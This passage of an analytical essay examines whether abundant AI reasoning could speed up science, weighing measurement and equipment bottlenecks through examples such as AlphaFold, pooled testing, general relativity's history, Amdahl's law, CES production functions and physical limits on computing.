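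Both times, people reasoned sensibly from good data to a hidden planet, and they found out which planet was real by looking through a telescope. In Neptune's case, reanalysis eliminated most of the searching by narrowing it to a small patch of sky, but astronomers still had to look there.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, argues that records from one research programme can be used to test claims from another if they include the experimental conditions and instrument calibration. A large archive without those details may be less useful than a small one that has them.

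### Predicting instead of measuring

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To measure the shape, a laboratory typically purifies the protein, grows crystals of it and works out where the atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays. AlphaFold is a neural network that predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain, which is cheap to determine. It learned from shapes people had already measured, and it doesn't simulate the folding. It also compares related proteins from many species, because molecules that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution.

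*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the same work would take 300 billion research-hours in laboratories. If that covers all the structures, it comes to 1,500 hours each, or about nine months of one person's time, which is plausible. Their other figure, 80 years, is harder to understand. Laboratories have recently added about 15,000 structures a year to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, and at that pace 200 million would take more than 13,000 years. The 80 years must refer to a much smaller batch or assume much faster laboratories, but the time saved is enormous on any of these figures.

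However, laboratories had already spent half a century measuring the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, or one for about every 2,000 later predicted.

A predicted shape also leaves out much of what biologists want to know. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does or fully predict its biological properties, and that laboratory methods give a more detailed picture of the small molecules attached to it, which matter for drugs. A later version, AlphaFold 3, does predict the way many such molecules bind, but a molecule that binds well may still be unsafe to take.

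Simulation in the strict sense, where a computer works through the laws governing a system, also depends on measurement. It is most trustworthy in conditions where someone has checked it against reality. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI systems propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations reduce these to forty. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two, so instrument time has become the bottleneck.

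### Choosing what to measure

Researchers who have to measure something can still choose what. A standard way to compare possible experiments is by expected information gain. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty about it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which comes out in bits. Two equally likely answers make one bit of uncertainty, and a thousand make about ten. The expected information gain of an experiment is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty that will remain once the result is in. If everyone can already predict the result, the gain is zero.

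Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, and that a test can detect any contamination. Testing the samples one at a time may take 999 tests. This is inefficient because the first test has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being positive and yields about 0.011 bits of information on average. A mixture of half the samples has an even chance of testing positive, so testing it yields one bit, nearly ninety times as much.

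We can number the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits. We then make one mixture for each digit position, using a little of every sample that has a 1 there, and test all ten mixtures at the same time. If sample 613 is the contaminated one, the results, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, are 1001100101, which is 613 in binary.

Ten tests are therefore enough, and no scheme of yes/no tests can guarantee success with fewer. Nine tests have only 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of results, so at least two of the 1,000 samples would share a set and couldn't be told apart. More thinking can cut the number of tests by 99%, from 1,000 to ten, but no further. It also can't shorten the test itself, so if a test takes a day, the answer takes at least a day.

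But the bound applies only to yes/no tests, so a better instrument can get past it even though better reasoning can't. Suppose the laboratory knows how strong the contamination is and has an instrument that measures the amount precisely. It could then mix one drop from the first sample, two from the second and so on, and identify the contaminated sample from a single reading. On the other hand, ten tests may be too few in practice, because the test has to detect one bad sample diluted among about 500, and two bad samples would give a misleading number.

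Real laboratories use less extreme versions. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples to test US Army recruits for syphilis. If 1% of recruits are infected, testing mixed blood from groups of eleven and then retesting only the members of positive groups takes about a fifth as many tests as testing everyone separately.

Calculating expected information gain also requires a list of possible answers, which is easy to make for numbered samples but hard for unknown laws of nature. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a test of whether AI models can discover such laws. ARIA put models into five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and gave them a few simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to find the rules by experiment. In the chemistry world,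 the best of three runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months, so these results are a poor guide to how well models could eventually do, but they show that models can work out some unfamiliar rules when they can choose their own experiments.

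### Many tests at once, and faster ones

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a test is right 80% of the time, the majority result of eleven tests is right nearly 99% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Repetition doesn't correct a flaw that all the tests share. For example, if a drug harms people but not mice, testing it on more mice won't reveal the harm.

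DNA sequencing shows how much faster instruments can become. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years, and most of its machines read a fragment of DNA by making copies that stopped at every possible letter and then sorting the copies by length. Later machines fixed hundreds of millions of fragments to a surface, added one letter at a time to all of them, and photographed the surface after each addition. Each addition still took minutes, but these machines were faster because they read all the fragments at the same time. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from around $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 by the middle of the 2010s. In 2021 a team at Stanford University used another method, with 48 sequencing cells running in parallel, to sequence a patient's genome in just over five hours.

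Sequencing a human genome took thirteen years in the original project and five hours in 2021, which is more than 20,000 times faster. This slightly overstates how much the machines improved, because the later ones can match fragments against the genome that the original project assembled. Even so, a 1990 estimate of how long sequencing must take, based on the machines of the time, would have been useless by 2021.

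Chemists and engineers spent years testing enzymes, dyes and surfaces to develop the new machines, and a larger workforce would have had to do much of that testing too. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and proposes one bacterium that makes a whole set of candidate drugs and another that takes instructions by radio. Perhaps someone will build these, but they would be new biology, and developing them would itself take experiments.

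### Building for every answer

Sometimes people can avoid waiting for an answer by making something that works either way. Engineers did this with NTS-2, a test satellite for the Global Positioning System (GPS) launched in 1977. They included a circuit that could correct the rate of its atomic clock for the effect predicted by Einstein's theory, and left it off at first. Over about twenty days, the clock gained some 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, within 1% of the prediction, so they switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares also use GPS as an example, though in their slightly different account the satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's theory and one not.

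So they prepared for both outcomes and then ran the test anyway. The preparation saved time by letting them launch before everyone agreed about the theory. The amount of preparation grows quickly, though, since ten independent yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The method also fails when the wrong option does damage, which is why a doctor can't give a patient every candidate drug in case one works.

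### How little did Einstein have to go on?

General relativity is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of how far a good mind can get with very little data. They say the eight years it took to test the theory on new data didn't delay any real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already shown it was right.

Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915, and British astronomers tested it three and a half years later, during the solar eclipse of May 1919. They photographed stars near the Sun to see how far its gravity bent their light. The gap is eight years only if counted from 1911, when Einstein first calculated the bending, and his figure then was half of what the finished theory predicts. An accurate test at the time would have shown that the 1911 figure was wrong.

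Einstein also had more to work with than "little data" suggests. In 1882 the astronomer Simon Newcomb refined the estimate of Mercury's excess precession to 42.95 arcseconds a century. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a change in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion and found that any effect was less than a twentieth of what they expected. Two years later Loránd Eötvös showed that different materials fall at the same rate to within one part in 20 million. Mathematicians had also spent half a century developing the geometry of curved spaces, which Einstein needed to write his equations. The measurements were few but extremely precise. Ni calculates that Mercury's anomaly became visible only when astronomers knew its orbit to about one part in a hundred million.

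Several theories could account for Mercury's excess precession, because it is a single number and a formula with an adjustable constant can match any single number. One proposal changed Newton's law so that gravity weakened with distance slightly faster than the inverse square. Paul Gerber's 1898 law, which made gravity depend on velocity, gave the right value for Mercury, but physicists rejected it on theoretical grounds, as *When effective theories predict* (2011) recounts. In 1913, Einstein's draft theory had a simpler rival by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström. According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), the two had almost the same observable consequences, and neither gave Mercury's orbit correctly.

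The finished theory did far better, because it gave the right value with no constant to adjust. That was strong evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the age of the observations didn't matter. But in 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published another theory with no adjustable constants. It agreed with Einstein's on Mercury, the bending of starlight and the effect of gravity on the colour of light. For decades physicists thought no experiment could tell the two apart, and some discussed whether to choose between them on grounds of beauty or philosophy.

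*On the Multiple Deaths of Whitehead's Theory of Gravity*, by Gibbons and Will, describes how Whitehead's 1922 theory failed. In 1971 Will showed that the theory implied tides in the solid Earth that instruments would have detected. The predicted effect is at least a hundred times larger than measurements allow. Timing laser pulses reflected from the Moon also rules out the theory, by a factor of 400, and so do observations of two stars that orbit each other, one of which emits regular radio pulses. Nobody could have made the laser or radio measurements in 1922. But physicists could have calculated the tides decades earlier than they did, so part of the delay was due to too little thinking.

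Yudkowsky made a more extreme claim, which the blogger titotal quotes and examines, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He meant only that it would have thought of the theory, perhaps while still preferring Newton's. Three frames might suggest general relativity to a mind that already had the mathematics, but they would give it no reason to believe the theory, because at the Earth's surface its predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect.

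Conceptual problems delayed Einstein's theory of general relativity longer than a lack of data did. He started work on it in 1907. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations close to the final ones, but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, estimates that this error delayed the theory by two years. A large workforce of careful checkers might well have saved most of that time. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that language models could have found the theory. He thinks they could derive its consequences but not invent its starting assumptions, because Newton's law fit observations so closely that a pattern-finder would have had almost no errors to correct.

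People have begun to test this by training models only on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a model trained on nothing written after 1900. When its maker gave it descriptions of experiments known at the time, it mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into independent pulses, which is close to quantum theory. The model was small and had little training data, so this is weak evidence about the best current systems. A clean test is also hard to run. Another model, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because its training data included misdated and mixed-up texts.

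### The measurement nobody has made

DeBardeleben assumes for the sake of argument that machines become better and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done by computer. He then expects what he calls a scarcity inversion, in which hypotheses and analyses become plentiful and the scarce things are good choices of question, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions, and institutions with the authority to act on them.

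He considers the objection that abundant reasoning should also make it easier to choose questions and check conclusions, since both are partly reasoning. He answers that some tasks depend on something inference can't supply: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." Telescopes have a limited number of nights, and an astronomer who missed a particular exploding star can't go back and observe it. Automated laboratories, where AI systems choose each experiment and robots carry it out, help most when samples and procedures are standard. They help much less with fieldwork or research that needs one of a few large machines.

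Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put a number on this. In his model a researcher picks one hypothesis at a time to test. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. The chance of a productive pick is

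β + (1 − β)r

If nearly all hypotheses are useless, r is close to zero and the chance of picking a useful one is close to β. A researcher with β = 0.9 then progresses nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, which is the maximum advantage. The advantage shrinks when r is larger, because random picks often succeed. In his simulations, a perfect chooser needed about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took a hundred.

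The ceiling of nine depends on assigning ordinary researchers a value of 0.1. If the value were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. Luuk's model also leaves out most of what makes thinking useful in a laboratory. The researcher in his model can't pool samples, run tests side by side or build a faster instrument, so the model couldn't reproduce the drop from 999 tests to ten. It is still true that choosing better hypotheses reduces the number of tests without shortening each one.

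He also argues that even discoveries made by reasoning had to wait for confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a particle connected with the origin of mass, in 1964 and detected it in 2012. But they spent most of those 48 years building a powerful enough collider, and only about two years collecting the decisive data. Faster engineering could have avoided much of the wait, though they would still have needed the measurement.

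People can do without a measurement when what they already know is enough to predict its result. Le Verrier worked out Neptune's position before anyone had measured it, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, most of which nobody has measured. So DeBardeleben's sentence about unmade measurements is true, but it proves less than it seems to. Better reasoning makes such predictions possible more often, by finding consequences that others had missed and ruling out theories that don't fit. But when the remaining theories all fit the existing data and disagree about the next result, more analysis of that data can't settle which is right.

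No observation available in 1913 favoured either Einstein's draft theory of gravity or Nordström's rival theory, as Weinstein (2012) explains in *The Einstein-Nordström Theory*. But Einstein's draft implied that the Sun bends starlight and Nordström's theory implied that it doesn't, so photographs of stars near the Sun during an eclipse could test one against the other. Astronomers travelled to the Russian Empire for the eclipse of August 1914. The First World War broke out while they were there, the Russians detained the German party, and clouds blocked an American expedition's view. Good photographs would have refuted both theories, because Einstein's draft predicted only half the true bending.

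Physicists no longer need an eclipse to measure how much the Sun bends light. Since 1969 radio astronomers have measured the bending in daylight, using radio waves from distant galaxies that pass behind the Sun. A civilisation with far more thinkers might have built radio telescopes by 1913 and avoided travelling to an eclipse, but it would still have had to point a telescope near the Sun to measure the bending.

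## How much can the remaining slow steps hold back research?

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which people spend nine thinking and one making measurements. If the thinking becomes instant, the project takes one year, which is ten times faster. Better thinking can't speed it up further, because only the measurements remain.

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who reasoned in a similar way in 1967 about computers with many processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work goes S times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

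1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

With f = 0.9, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. In Duraisamy's example, speeding up 40% of the work ninetyfold makes the whole only about 65% faster.

The formula assumes that the other 10% stays fixed, which Duraisamy admits is simplistic. In the search for one contaminated sample among a thousand, for instance, better planning cut the number of tests from 999 to ten. If the people on the ten-year project could do the year of measurement in a month, the project would run 120 times faster instead of ten times. Under Amdahl's law, that month would then limit any further speedup.

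People can also use extra speed to do more instead of finishing sooner. In 1988 John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reported speed-ups of about a thousandfold on a computer with 1,024 processors. They achieved this by giving the machine bigger problems, in which the part that had to run in sequence hardly grew. Physicists with unlimited analysts could likewise learn much more from a year of measurement, though this doesn't help someone waiting for one particular answer.

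### Thinking with fixed equipment

Amdahl's law treats research as a list of steps, each of a known length. Economists usually prefer a more flexible formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K the amount of equipment and L the amount of intellectual labour. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much equipment counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so enough thinkers could make up for having no instruments. When ρ is below zero, keeping either input fixed limits how fast research can go. Many economists instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below one whenever ρ is below zero.

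We can find that maximum pace by setting K, L and Y to 1 today and giving the inputs equal weights. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). The table shows how many times faster research would go at that limit with today's equipment.

| ρ | 1,000 times the thinking | 10 million times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
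| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 26 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 166 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 3,162 | no ceiling |

MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively project that AI research effort will grow by a factor of ten million in the decade after AI matches human researchers. With ten million times the thinking, a small change in ρ makes an enormous difference, whereas with a thousand times the thinking the last three rows are fairly close together. Amdahl's law is the special case ρ = −1, where a weight of 0.1 on equipment gives the same tenfold ceiling as the ten-year project.

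### What is ρ for AI research?

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, uses this formula to ask how fast AI software could improve if AI systems did the research without any increase in computing power for experiments. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ, which come from other parts of the economy, range from −1.2 to −0.15. These values would limit the rate of improvement to between a little under 2 and about 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI had used −0.4, from a study of US manufacturing, which implies a limit of less than six times today's pace.

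Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and a forecast about AI has to extrapolate over many factors of ten. They measure the effect of adding workers but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might reorganise in this way within days or weeks.

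He also argues that the published estimates imply absurdly low ceilings, with trillions of superintelligent researchers speeding up AI software less than tenfold. He finds this implausible because they could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every piece of code. This is his weakest reason, since it rests on a judgement about the point in dispute, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His point about extrapolation is stronger, but it is a reason to distrust any value of ρ at these scales, including his own guess of −0.2 to 0.

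Davidson also replies that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, so the number of experiments can grow without more chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, almost as large as the biggest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't allow more of these, because the biggest runs use the better algorithms too. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. The number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the missing experiments,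 but that would support his claim that labour can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, a company should respond by buying much more computing per researcher, and if they are strict complements, it should hardly change the mix. Whitfill and Wu compared computing per researcher with relative prices between 2014 and 2024 and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and implies no ceiling.

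When Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinkers achieve nothing without extra experiments. So the same data support either no ceiling or no speed-up, depending on whether the input is raw computing power or near-frontier experiments. There were only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. They point out that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments, so their second estimate could be badly wrong.

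The disagreement about ρ is therefore far from resolved. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that AI systems achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year on existing hardware.

### Weak links

Research involves many tasks besides thinking and running equipment, and a few slow ones can hold back the rest. Economists call these slow tasks weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the CES formula to the separate tasks in a research project. He notes that about a third of research spending currently goes on things other than people. If machines became infinitely good at everything this third pays for, and the formula's exponent were −1, research would go only 2.25 times faster.

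Removing a third of the burden leaves two thirds, so Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory also no longer pays for the tasks AI does, so it can spend 50% more on the remaining ones. This gives another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need telescopes, buildings or chemicals, the total would be 1.44.

The limit is much higher if machines also take over tasks that people do now. Infinitely good machines would make research four times faster if they took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225 times faster if they took over 90%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects large gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in drug development or particle physics.

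His exponent of −1 comes from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined how a team's results depended on its stronger and weaker members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The exponent was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. This is better evidence than manufacturing data because it comes from research, but it concerns people working with people. We can only guess whether a superhuman analyst and a slow centrifuge would combine in the same way.

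Jones also argues, more simply, that economists don't understand the economy millions of times better than they did before computers, even though a computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar point in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than the computers people had in the 1970s, but it hasn't made its user 100 million times more productive. An earlier version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. But both decisions are intellectual labour, and his examples concern machines that did only part of the thinking, so they are weaker evidence about machines that could also choose the hypothesis.

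Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much weak links have slowed the whole US economy. They find that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, 87% of the private business sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The draft is preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic". But the result makes sense, because automating a task that people still do slowly can help much more than improving the machine for a task that is already cheap.

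They project that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. So even when weak links hold growth back strongly, the forecast depends mostly on how quickly machines take over new tasks.

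Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure that speed for AI research. Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do. With unlimited AI labour, research capacity reaches at most

(number of human researchers) × h^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli takes σ to be 0.61, so halving h raises the ceiling almost sixfold, and cutting h from 10% to 1% raises it about 370-fold. Benjamin Jones's figures follow the same rule. His exponent of −1 means σ is 0.5, so cutting the human tasks to a tenth of their previous number multiplies the ceiling by 100, from 2.25 to 225.

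To estimate how fast h is shrinking, Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled roughly every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as the 96 tasks in the test do, each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining work. The ceiling set by human tasks would then rise easily fast enough for AI progress to keep accelerating. The tighter constraint is efficiency, the amount of research done per unit of computing. Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the minimum of 2 needed for acceleration.

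Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which allow for the uncertainty in all these inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what it would take for the whole of technology to advance by a century in a decade. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

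growth rate of technology = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for duplicated work. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

The estimate of β comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that effective research effort had risen roughly twentyfold since 1930 while technology kept advancing at about the same rate. With λ at 0.75, this gives a β of 2.4. Each time the technology level doubles, the same amount of research then produces about a fifth as much growth, so effort has to keep rising for growth to stay steady. If effort rises by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

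Genewein and colleagues accept that ideas get harder to find but suspect that, with hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers, this would be "only a minor friction". That may be right while the number of researchers keeps growing faster than the old 4%. If it jumped once and then returned to that rate, technology would grow faster for a while, but its growth rate would eventually fall back to 1.25%.

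Making research ten times faster straight away takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder, effort must also grow ten times as fast as before, at a rate MacAskill and Moorhouse put at 40% a year. After ten years the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 600-fold. This is somewhat low, because ten years of 4% growth compressed into one year comes to 48%, which raises the total to about 1,100-fold. If effort instead starts at today's level and grows at a steady rate, most of the extra researchers arrive late, and the same progress over the decade takes an increase of about 2,600-fold. All three figures are far below the ten million-fold growth in the conservative projection, which MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate would bring more than three hundred years of progress in ten.

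But that calculation treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that laboratory equipment, physical work and experiments that must run in sequence would slow progress. They still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the best experiments. People could also move into running experiments directed by AI systems, until robots took over.

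They don't put a number on this correction, but the CES formula gives a rough one. If thinking is unlimited, effective research effort rises in proportion to equipment. At ρ = −0.2, it can reach 32 times today's level with today's equipment, so a thousandfold increase needs about 31 times as much equipment, or growth of 41% a year for ten years. At ρ = −1, it needs 500 times as much, or 86% a year. Equipment here is measured by what the instruments can do, not what they cost, so better designs count as growth. Between 2001 and the mid-2010s, the amount of DNA that could be sequenced per dollar grew by more than 86% a year. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, which is roughly 41% a year. Telescopes and hospital wards have improved much more slowly than that.

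A richer economy could also pay for more equipment. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's two forecasts depend on the same condition, so much of the disagreement is about how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated. A simulated singularity is best read as a sign that growth would be fast until something outside the model stopped it.

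MacAskill and Moorhouse's own most serious doubt concerns the case in which the tasks that people can do side by side run out. Their equation for it, in a footnote, replaces the power of S with a logarithm:

growth rate of technology = c × ln(S)

With ten million times the effort, this gives 19.6% growth, which is not far above the tenfold increase they need, and they write that "the case no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find. In fact the variant falls short, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade and averages about half that, which gives roughly seventy years of progress. With β back at 2.4, the decade brings about 35 years of progress. So their main forecast depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of effort keeps helping as much as the last.

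### How many researchers can work at once?

Phil Trammell, who suggested the logarithm, has since developed the idea further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. With a good enough simulation of the production line, they could test many changes at once, but they would have to build the simulation first.

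In Trammell's model, the research effort that counts is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that present tools can use at the same time. He calls these tools parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more computing power. Trammell believes that in the past researchers were usually scarcer than ways of using them, but that this could change if the number of artificial researchers exploded.

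Trammell shows that AI research can't be divided up so that everything is tried at once, however many chips a company has. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all would take a structure vastly larger than the observable universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they need results from earlier attempts to choose well. Many training runs also consist of calculations that have to be done in sequence. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model are easy to brief because they start out with the same knowledge, but they also tend to make the same mistakes.

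Whether and when progress accelerates depends on how fast the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts of accelerating progress still hold. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

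Nobody knows which case applies, although Trammell proposes an experiment with growing teams of AI agents that could help find out. He also lists possible ways around the constraint, such as making AI researchers much more intelligent instead of just more numerous, and training them to think differently from one another. His argument is therefore mainly a warning about forecasts that simply count researchers.

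### Which of these ceilings could move?

Every ceiling in these models depends on something staying fixed that more thinking could change. The share of tasks that only people can do falls as AI systems improve. Equipment gets better, and researchers find methods that need less of it, which amounts to a higher ρ. Trammell says his constraint isn't necessarily a hard physical limit, because people with better tools might redesign and rebuild the robot factory much more quickly. These limits are all soft, but they could still determine how much science gets done in a particular decade. Raising them also takes research, and Trammell points out that work on improving coordination is itself limited by how many researchers can usefully work at once.

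A hard limit would need an input that no tool could improve, most likely time. Suppose a discovery takes fifty rounds of experiment, each depending on the result of the one before, and no possible instrument can finish a round in less than a week. The discovery would then take at least fifty weeks, however many researchers and however much money were available. But to establish that limit, someone would have to show two things that an economic model can't: that all fifty rounds are necessary, when a better theory might cut them to five, and that the one-week minimum is set by nature rather than by current instruments.

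## Which limits does physics set on research?

Physical law rules out very little of what researchers want to do. More often it sets a minimum for the time, mass or energy required. For example, no transmitter can send a message faster than light, but the delay this causes depends on where the experiment is. Light crosses a laboratory in well under a millionth of a second. An operator on Earth who steers a robot on Mars waits between six and 45 minutes for each reply, so a thousand steps that depend on one another would take days or weeks. If the robot chose its own next step, nearly all of that delay would disappear.

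The speed of light sets a hard limit on how quickly we can act at a distance, but it limits observation much less. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so someone running an experiment there by remote control would wait more than eight years for the result of each command. But an astronomer can observe the star tonight, because its light has already reached us.

### How far is computing from its physical limits?

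Thinking has a physical price too. A computer's memory stores bits, each of which can be 0 or 1. Resetting a bit to 0 reduces its possible states from two to one. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. They gain it as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum is

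E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's bound to estimate the maximum energy efficiency of AI chips. A joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits. If each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13, which left room for roughly a three-million-fold improvement, though only about 200-fold seems possible with the present kind of chip. The bound applies only when a computer discards information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use even less energy.

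Forethought estimates that better software could add a factor of about 10^12, and that making more chips could add 10^5 using the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10^14 using all the Sun's output. The software figure is the least reliable, because it compares the computing assumed for training a future AI model with the computing a human brain does while growing up. With Earth's sunlight alone, the three factors multiply to about 10^23. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection for the decade after parity requires a factor of only 10^7, and their aggressive one 10^14. Forethought acknowledges that money, regulation or diminishing returns could stop the growth much earlier, but the physics of computing probably won't stop it within that decade.

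### Reactions and growth

Chemical reactions are slower than computers, and people often treat their rates as fixed. The usual formula, which the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1889, is

rate = A × e^(−E/RT)

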